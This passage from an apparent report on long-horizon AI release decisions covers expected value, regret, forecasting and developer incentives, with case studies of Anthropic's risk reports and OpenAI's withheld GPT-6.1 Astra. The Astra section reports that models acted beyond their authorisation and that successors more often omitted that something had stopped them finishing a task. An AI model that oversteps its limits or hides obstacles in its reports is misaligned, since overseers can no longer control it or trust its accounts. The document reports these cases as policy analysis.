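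## Combining the estimates and making the decision

The earlier steps produce estimates of things such as what users gain, what attackers might do, how soon substitutes will arrive and how rivals will respond. To compare the options, an assessor has to add these estimates up on one scale, and can easily count the same effect twice.

### Counting each effect once

The table shows what publishing the example model's weights adds compared with offering only hosted access. The figures are in billions of dollars over the developer's chosen horizon and depend on how quickly attackers would otherwise find a substitute.

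| What open weights add | Substitutes come quickly | Substitutes come slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to users who need the weights | +5 | +5 |
| Protection by defenders whom the hosted service excludes | +6 | +3 |
| Attacks by people who would otherwise lack the capability | −2 | −20 |
| Changes in rivals' behaviour and in norms | −1 | −4 |
| Total | +8 | −16 |

The attacks row covers everything attackers do with the published copies, in the first year and every later year. An assessor who subtracts another sum because nobody can withdraw the weights counts the later attacks twice. Commey avoids this by keeping ordinary misuse in the yearly figures and using a separate one-time loss only for permanent damage that those figures leave out.

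Other overlaps are harder to notice. If the assessor measured the benefits by asking hospitals what they would pay for the model, their answers already include the value of the break-ins they expect to avoid, so part of the second row repeats the first. The first three rows are already lower because a rival's expected release would have given people a substitute, so the last row should include only what the rival does differently because of this release. A score for hosted access that assumes the developer will withdraw the model if things go badly already includes the option value. A discount rate that allows for catastrophes already reduces later benefits for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy them.

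To check for overlaps, the assessor can imagine that a single effect, such as a break-in at one hospital, does not happen. If this changes more than one row, the assessor has probably counted that effect more than once.

### Expected value and regret

The developer can also give defenders the model first and publish the weights later. The next table adds this option.

| Option | Substitutes come quickly | Substitutes come slowly |
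|---|---|---|
| Open weights now | 8 | −10 |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 5 | 4 |
| Hosted access only | 0 | 6 |

Only differences within a column affect the choice, so the zero for hosted access does not mean that it achieves nothing. Open weights look better the faster attackers find substitutes, as in Commey's model. The window does fairly well in both cases.

One rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If the two cases are equally likely, the window is worth 4.5, hosted access 3 and open weights −1. If *p* is the probability that substitutes come quickly, the three options are worth

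- open weights: 8p − 10(1 − p) = 18p − 10
- window: 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p
- hosted access: 6(1 − p) = 6 − 6p

The window beats hosted access when *p* is above 2/7, or about 0.29, and beats open weights when *p* is below 14/17, or about 0.82. An assessor who thinks *p* is between 0.4 and 0.7 does not need a better estimate, because the window is the best choice throughout that range.

The minimax regret rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given case is the difference between its score and the best score available in that case.

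| Option | Regret if quickly | Regret if slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights now | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Defender-first window | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hosted access only | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Both rules favour the window unless *p* is very low or very high. If *p* is 0.1, hosted access has an expected value of 5.4 and the window only 4.1, but the window still has the smallest maximum regret. A developer that followed the regret rule would give up 1.3 in expected value to protect against a case with a one in ten chance. That is hard to defend if there is good evidence that *p* is 0.1.

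Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result of the regret rule. Suppose the developer adds the option of keeping the model internal, which scores −5 if substitutes come quickly and 14 if they come slowly. The best score for slow substitutes is now 14, so the window's largest regret rises to 10. Hosted access still has a largest regret of 8, open weights have 24 and internal use has 13. The rule now favors hosted access over the window, although neither option's scores have changed.

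Expected value is therefore the better main rule when the assessor has evidence about the probabilities, such as the measured lag of open-weight models. Regret is more useful as a check when the assessor has little idea of *p*, because it shows how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternatives.

### Which assumptions to vary first

An assessor should start with the estimates that could most easily change the decision. For each one, they work out how far it would have to change before another option became best, then ask whether an error of that size is plausible. The table applies this method to the example, starting from a *p* of 0.5 and changing one estimate at a time.

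| Estimate | Value used | The choice changes if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that substitutes come quickly | 0.5 | Below 0.29 or above 0.82 |
| Window's score if substitutes come slowly | 4 | Below 1 |
| Attacks that open weights add if substitutes come slowly | 20 | Below 9 |
| Benefits to users who need the weights | 5 | Above 10.5 |

The benefits to users would have to be more than twice as large as estimated to change the decision, so refining that figure can wait. The window's score deserves more attention because it depends on defenders installing repairs in time, and many of the open-source projects that received reports through Project Glasswing had not installed them after five months.

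Changing one estimate at a time can miss combinations that would change the decision. If *p* were 0.7 and the added attacks cost $12 billion, open weights would be the best option, at 5.0 against 4.7 for the window, but neither change alone would be enough to make it the best.

The developer can use the same figures to calculate the most that further research could be worth. With perfect knowledge of which case is true, it would score 8 half the time and 6 half the time, an average of 7. That is 2.5 more than the window's 4.5, so the developer should spend no more than $2.5 billion on finding out, including the cost of delay. If *p* were already 0.1, perfect knowledge would be worth only $0.8 billion.

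### Commey's sensitivity tests

Commey compared four release policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. He chose a range for each of 13 inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of low-skill misuse and the benefits of wide access, and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of values spread evenly across those ranges.

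Each of the four policies was best at some of the points, and controlled access was best at 18.3% of them. That share depended heavily on the inputs. It was 2.5% in the quarter of the range with the least low-skill misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access grew, but only from 25.3% to 12.9% as well-resourced attackers found substitutes faster. A developer that argues only about how fast its rivals are catching up may therefore be neglecting the more important questions of how much low-skill misuse to expect and how much wider access would help.

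Commey then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Share of wins, narrow ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 0.5% | 10.6% |

Open weights with safeguards won most often in every version, but with the wide ranges their lead over controlled access was only about one percentage point.

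These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, because they count every point equally and nobody has shown that the points are equally likely. They also change when the analyst redraws the ranges, even if the analyst has learned nothing new. The shares in the example depend on the range too. If *p* varies evenly from 0 to 1, the window is best over 54% of the range. If it varies from 0.2 to 0.6, the window is best over 79%, and open weights are never best.

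A count of wins also doesn't show their size. In the main test, 118 of the window's 642 wins were by less than 0.01 units, while the typical gap between the best and second-best policy was about 0.23 units. In those 118 cases, it hardly matters whether the developer picks the window or the second-best policy.

The tests are also of limited use for long-term questions because Commey uses a discount rate of 35% a year and does not vary it. An effect ten years away then counts for about 3% of its size, so the results barely help in judging lasting changes to institutions. Someone who cares about those changes would have to rerun the model with a much lower rate and add the lasting effects separately.

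### How accurate long-range forecasts are

Some of the estimates concern the next year and others the next fifty, and people are much better at forecasting the near future. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Many did little better than chance, and their accuracy declined towards chance for events about five years ahead.

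Slow-moving subjects are somewhat easier to forecast. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with some long-range questions, but an assessor cannot assume that it will help with a particular one.

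AI has moved quickly, and forecasters have recently underestimated its progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-range questions) expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. An assessor who relied on such forecasts would have planned for an adaptation buffer that was far too long.

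In the example, the estimate of *p* is therefore much more reliable than the estimated $4 billion loss from changes in rivals' behaviour and norms. The assessor can make the loss estimate easier to check by forecasting early signs of the loss. If the release is going to weaken testing across the industry for decades, some rivals will probably shorten their tests within a year. The developer could record a 70% chance that at least two will do so.

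A common way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A developer whose forecasts average worse than 0.25 over many releases has little reason to trust its own long-range estimates. A good score is weaker evidence that those estimates can be trusted, because being right about next year does not prove that someone will be right about 2060.

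### The cluelessness problem

Some philosophers doubt that even much better forecasting would be enough to tell which actions are right. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman out of pity. The bandit cannot know that she will be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action affects who is born later, so people can foresee only a tiny part of its consequences. Lenman argues that if whether an action is right depends on all its consequences, people have almost no idea which actions are right.

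Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that opposing possibilities cancel out in the expected value when nothing makes one more likely than the other. Releasing a model might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, for instance, but so might withholding it. She thinks a harder problem remains when there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, open weights help both safety research and capability research, but the two effects are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

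One reply is that the assessor should settle on a best guess anyway and maximise expected value. This always gives an answer, but the answer may depend on an arbitrary choice between 52% and 55%, as it did in Greenblatt's case for open weights.

Another approach is to use a range of probabilities and reject only the options that do worse than some alternative across the whole range. If the assessor can say only that *p* is between 0.2 and 0.6, they can reject open weights, because the window does better at every value in that range. Hosted access and the window both remain, and the developer could choose between them on other grounds, such as how easily it can reverse each one. But this approach stops working if the uncertain effects are large. Suppose open weights also change the far future by an amount somewhere between −$20 billion and +$20 billion. At a *p* of 0.5, open weights are the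 best option if that amount is above $5.5 billion and the worst if it is zero, so the assessor can no longer reject them.

Tarsney's argument that most effects fade suggests a third reply. It is persuasive for a company's testing habits, but much less so for anything that could become permanent. Finally, an assessor could set aside the effects that nobody can judge and decide based on the rest. Most people do this in practice, and it seems reasonable for the example model, which has large foreseeable effects and obscure distant ones. But the neglected effects may be the largest, so the developer should at least state which ones it has left out.

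### Private and social incentives

The calculation so far identifies the best option for society, but a company usually makes the decision. Commey represents a developer's own interest as its profit minus the share of its model's harm that the developer expects to bear. The rest of the harm falls on other people, and the developer does not count it.

If substitutes arrive slowly, open weights add $20 billion in damage from attacks in the example. Suppose the developer expects lawsuits and lost reputation to cost it 5% of that, or $1 billion. It still gains from publishing if this raises its profits by more than $1 billion, perhaps by undercutting a competitor or making its model the industry standard. If substitutes instead arrive quickly, open weights are better for society by $8 billion, but a developer that would earn $2 billion more from hosted subscriptions has a reason to keep the model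 closed and describe that as caution.

A developer can also benefit from a model that it never sells. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An analyst told Axios that continuing to use such a model internally while others slowed down would probably help Anthropic reach human-level AI first. Withholding a model may protect the public, but it does not show that the company put the public's interest before its own.

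Investors also add pressure to release, because shareholders receive the profits from a release but bear only a little of the damage to outsiders. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion. Anthropic announced a training delay less than two weeks later, so going public has not made restraint impossible, but one short delay is not much evidence of how the company will behave when a delay is expensive.

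For these reasons, an assessor should calculate the result for society and the result for the developer separately. If the two results favor different options, someone outside the company needs to check the decision.

### What Anthropic's risk reports must argue

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in effect since July 2026, comes closest to requiring such a calculation. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and some internal ones. The report must describe the main threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

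The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create the same risks. This extra check is sensible because small increases in risk can add up.

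Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Trust can also request one. GovAI welcomes the reports but points out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

The first report, from February 2026, shows how little the policy requires on benefits. Anthropic made its overall risk-benefit determination in two sentences. It judged the risks low and concluded that its work passed a societal cost-benefit test because it kept the company in a position to do good. Anthropic supported this with a few pages of examples, including discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profit organisations, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, and safety methods that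 others have adopted. It did not estimate the total value of these benefits or compare different ways of releasing its models. It said that it might speed up the whole industry, and called that effect difficult to analyse.

The August report reached the same conclusion about costs and benefits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that the company obviously cannot be objective about this. He also praises the company for revealing embarrassing failures it could have hidden, and notes that the report's section on misaligned AI assesses only the risks from current models.

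METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks were low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish answered that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That danger is real, and it is also a convenient reason for a company to keep commercial secrets. Giving reviewers full access and letting them publish their conclusions is a reasonable compromise, provided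 the company cannot veto what they write. Anthropic had a veto over the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but did not use it.

Anthropic also publishes a yearly account of its progress towards long-term goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The *Public Benefit Report* (2026) looks further ahead than the Risk Reports, but it assesses the whole company rather than whether to release a particular model.

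### How OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of how the model behaved. CBS News reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorisation and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Astra was less lazy than earlier models but did not stay within its limits well enough. The delay came a week after the company paused training of its most advanced models, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

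Independent researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that OpenAI's information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

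In November, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. On two tests, however, the new models were more likely to omit that something had prevented them from finishing a task. The delay therefore seems to have led to progress on one of the two faults OpenAI had named and a mixed result on the other, how the model reports its work. The comparison is with the older public model, so it doesn't show how much better the new models are than the one OpenAI withheld.

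Neither company has published a long-horizon assessment, though both may have done more in private. OpenAI explained which standard the model had missed, but not what users would lose by waiting, how rivals might respond or what precedent the decision would set. Anthropic discusses benefits and its influence on the industry, but does not give a time horizon or estimate how long the effects will last. European regulation does not fill the gap either. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) argues that the AI Act has no mechanism for assessing benefits to society alongside risks.

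### What a decision record should contain

A developer can make a long-horizon assessment checkable by writing it down before the release. Commey recommends recording the time horizon, the groups the release affects, and each group's chance of having the capability with and without the release. The developer should also cite the evidence for how much harm or protection each group would produce, and state what would reopen the decision.

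For a decision with lasting effects, the developer should add to its record the options it rejected, the discount rate it used, whether it counted people who may never exist, and the result under other reasonable assumptions. The record should also include staff objections and the developer's dated forecasts, so that others can score the forecasts later. If some details would help attackers or rivals, the developer could show the full record only to an outside reviewer.

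The record should also state which events would prompt a review after the decision. Commey lists four that should each trigger one before the next generation of models: new foreign open weights, a large fall in the cost of using a model, evidence that people have removed its safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised defences. Each trigger needs a specific threshold, because a company under commercial pressure can decide that a vague one has not been met. The thresholds below are illustrative and were chosen for the example model.

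| Event | Threshold that reopens the decision | What to recalculate |
|---|---|---|
| New open weights | A downloadable model succeeds at 80% of the attacks the example model can complete | Probability that substitutes come quickly |
| Cheaper use | The cost of a working attack falls by half | How many low-skill attackers can afford one |
| Broken safeguards | Testers get past them in more than 5% of attempts | Harm from hosted access |
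| Undelivered defences | Fewer than half of the partners have installed repairs after 90 days | Value of the defender-first window |

These events can favour a wider or narrower release. New open weights raise *p*, which strengthens the case for publishing. If defences are not delivered, the window is less valuable, and hosted access could be the better choice when *p* is 0.5.

A developer may also discover that a fact in the original record was wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and it revised its February verdict for the worse (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Someone should therefore check regularly that the safeguards in the record are running, rather than wait for an attack to reveal that they are not.

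Reopening a decision is useful only while the developer can still change something, and it can change very little after publishing the weights. A developer that plans a defender-first window should therefore schedule a full review just before publishing the weights, and should not promise a publication date in advance.
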